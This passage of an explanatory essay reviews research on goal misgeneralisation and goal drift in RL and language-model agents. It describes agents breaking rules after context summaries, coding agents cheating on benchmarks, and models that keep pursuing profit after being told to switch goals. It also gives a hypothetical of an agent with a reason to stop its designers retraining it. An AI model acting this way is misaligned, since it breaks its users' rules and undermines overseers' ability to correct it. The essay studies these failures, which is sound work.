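The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is there in 99 mazes out of 100 and is worth one point. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages about 0.99 points, compared with 1 for a mouse that looks for the cheese. Training to maximize the average score therefore barely favors the mouse that looks for the cheese.

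The alternative is to train on *regret*, which is the best possible score in a maze minus the agent's score. The mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. A program that keeps choosing mazes with high regret will therefore show the mouse more and more cheese in other places, until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this prevents goal misgeneralisation if the program always finds the mazes with the most regret and the agent learns well enough from them.

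Real programs don't manage that. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests needed about the same share of revealing levels, though 1% was enough in a third task. All the regret methods worked with just 1% in the cheese maze. But with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because its estimates of the best possible score were poor. The most reliable version calculated that score exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real situations.

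An agent's unintended preferences can also be consistent but hard to guess in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, then offered them 276 different pairs of objects. A ranking inferred from some of an agent's choices predicted its choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained on a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

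Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. These agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage of training. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features of the second object. Brown and Young built a simple mathematical model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history. This is progress, though so far only for small networks in mazes.

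### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually get their goals from written instructions, and they can stop following them during a long task, which is called *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment firm. An agent had to buy shares either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards the other aim. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

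After 30 rounds, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when their instructions simply told them to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Drift fell considerably when the instructions stressed that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal.

In a harder test, the agent had to seek profit for a while to raise money and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were worse at selling the wrong kind of shares they already held than at avoiding buying more. The length of the text alone doesn't seem to cause the drift, because an equally long stretch of meaningless text produced much less of it. The agents may have been copying their own earlier behaviour, although Arike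 and colleagues call their evidence for this only suggestive.

Newer models resist this sort of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran several of them through 30 rounds of the profit task and found almost no drift. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests.

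Coding agents' goals can drift too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing rule, such as to skip a repeated login check to save time. The code contained comments against the rule. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. It hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Its training had apparently made it favour security over speed. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting privacy, so the direction of drift depends on the model.

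In GPT-5 mini, an older value from training overrode the goal in its instructions. This is roughly the reverse of fasting, in which a newly learned aim overrides an old drive.

### Rules that drop out of memory

A long task can produce more text than fits in an agent's context. The software running the agent then replaces the older text with a summary, and the agent loses any rule the summary leaves out. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. The assistant refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer, but sends it when asked again after the software has summarised its history.

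Chen tested seven models on nine rules. The models never broke a rule they could still read, but after a summary they broke the rules 30% of the time. In 81 cases that other models checked, agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 40% of those it left out. The summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones kept more of the rules.

Violations of company policies, such as spending limits, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 for norms that models mostly absorb in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Copying the rules back into the context after each summary took about 47 word pieces and reduced violations to zero.

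Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found similar losses in programming tasks that can run for hours. In a task with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth left out about two, even though the software's prompt included an instruction to keep any constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 19% of users' instructions, including 6% of those about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In these tests, though, agents began cheating before the first summary, so forgetting can't explain when they started.

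*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) calls the disappearance of a goal from later contexts *commitment drift*. It distinguishes this from *binding drift*, in which the agent still has its goal and knows about the relevant objects, but loses the connection between them. For example, an agent might remember not to delete the client's folder but forget which folder is the client's. A fixed cost function can similarly lose its connection to the object it was meant to track when the representation it takes as input changes.

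These results are a reason to keep important goals somewhere more durable than the agent's working text. Values in a model's weights should last at least as long as the task, though later training could change them. But a durable value can override what users ask for, as it did in GPT-5 mini. None of these agents had a drive outside the language model, so the studies can't show how stable a separate drive would be.

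### Permanent or correctable

The case for a permanent drive is strongest if the main danger comes from the agent's own learning. LeCun worried about this, and Shkolnikov's adaptive controllers did settle on an exploit. A permanent drive also protects against tampering, because if nobody can change an agent's aversion to hurting people, someone who steals the agent can't remove that aversion.

The opposite worry is that a permanent drive preserves its designers' mistakes. Grbic and Risi's formula, taken literally, rewarded some collisions, and an agent with that formula fixed in place could never have outgrown it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a mathematical result by Skalse and colleagues showing that even small errors matter. When a reward imperfectly matches what a designer wants, an agent that can behave in any way at all, including at random, can nearly always raise the reward while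 making the real outcome worse. There are exceptions when the agent has only a limited set of possible behaviours.

Evolution corrects bad drives when the animals that have them die or fail to breed. That doesn't help the caribou alive now, and nobody would choose to correct powerful machines this way.

Drift even has an advantage, because an agent that can't keep to a goal for long can't carry out a long deception. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also lack *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction. In one of their tests, they told models to maximise profit, then after 15 rounds replaced that instruction with one to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The models may not have noticed the change, but a designer trying to correct them would still have had the same problem.

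Part of this disagreement comes from the word "fixed", which can mean that the agent can't change its drive or that nobody can. Engineers could store a drive where the agent can't access it but let authorised people replace it. That would keep most of the protection against drift and still allow repairs.

A fixed instinct wouldn't make an agent's goals easy to repair. *The Veto Variable* argues that human override works against an agent's goal whatever that goal is, including one acquired through misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent was far too simple to plan around its designers, but a cleverer agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level would have a reason to stop them from retraining it to pursue coins. A new drive also doesn't erase what an agent learned from an old one. Brown and Young's agents kept some of their first preferences after 3 million steps of training on a new goal.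 If an agent's policy were frozen, changing its drive wouldn't change its behaviour at all.

For something as complicated as kindness, a correctable drive currently seems better than a permanent one, because nobody knows how to write a kindness drive and early versions will almost certainly contain mistakes. A permanent drive makes more sense for simple limits that are unlikely to need revision, such as the highest safe temperature for a robot's motor. People who trust the original designers more than their successors also have a reason to prefer permanent drives, because a company or government that can repair an agent's drives can also make them worse.

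### What a designer would have to hold fixed

An engineer who wanted complete stability would have to freeze every part of the agent, which would then learn nothing. Deciding which parts to freeze is more practical. An engineer can freeze some parts with little loss of learning, for example by protecting a few rules in the agent's memory and letting the rest change freely.

| Part held fixed | What this protects | What learning it costs | What can still go wrong |
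|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | The standard by which the agent judges states as good or bad | The agent can't revise the standard when it is mistaken or the world changes | Learned goals can differ from the drive, as in CoinRun |
| Representation that the drive reads | The connection between the drive and the things it is about | The drive can't make use of new or finer concepts, though the rest of the agent can if it has its own copy | The drive may not recognise new dangers |
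| Critic | The agent's estimates of which situations lead to good or bad results later | The agent can't learn that a familiar situation now leads somewhere else | A mistaken estimate becomes permanent, such as the value that the CoinRun critic gave to the wall |
| Policy | Behaviour that people have already tested | The agent can't gain new skills or adapt its old ones | Old habits can become harmful, as when Shkolnikov's frozen controllers steered away from food after their sensor signals were swapped |
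| Memory | Rules and instructions that the agent would otherwise lose | Very little if only the rules are fixed; if all memory is fixed, the agent can't keep track of its task | The agent can remember a rule and still break it, as Saebo and colleagues found |
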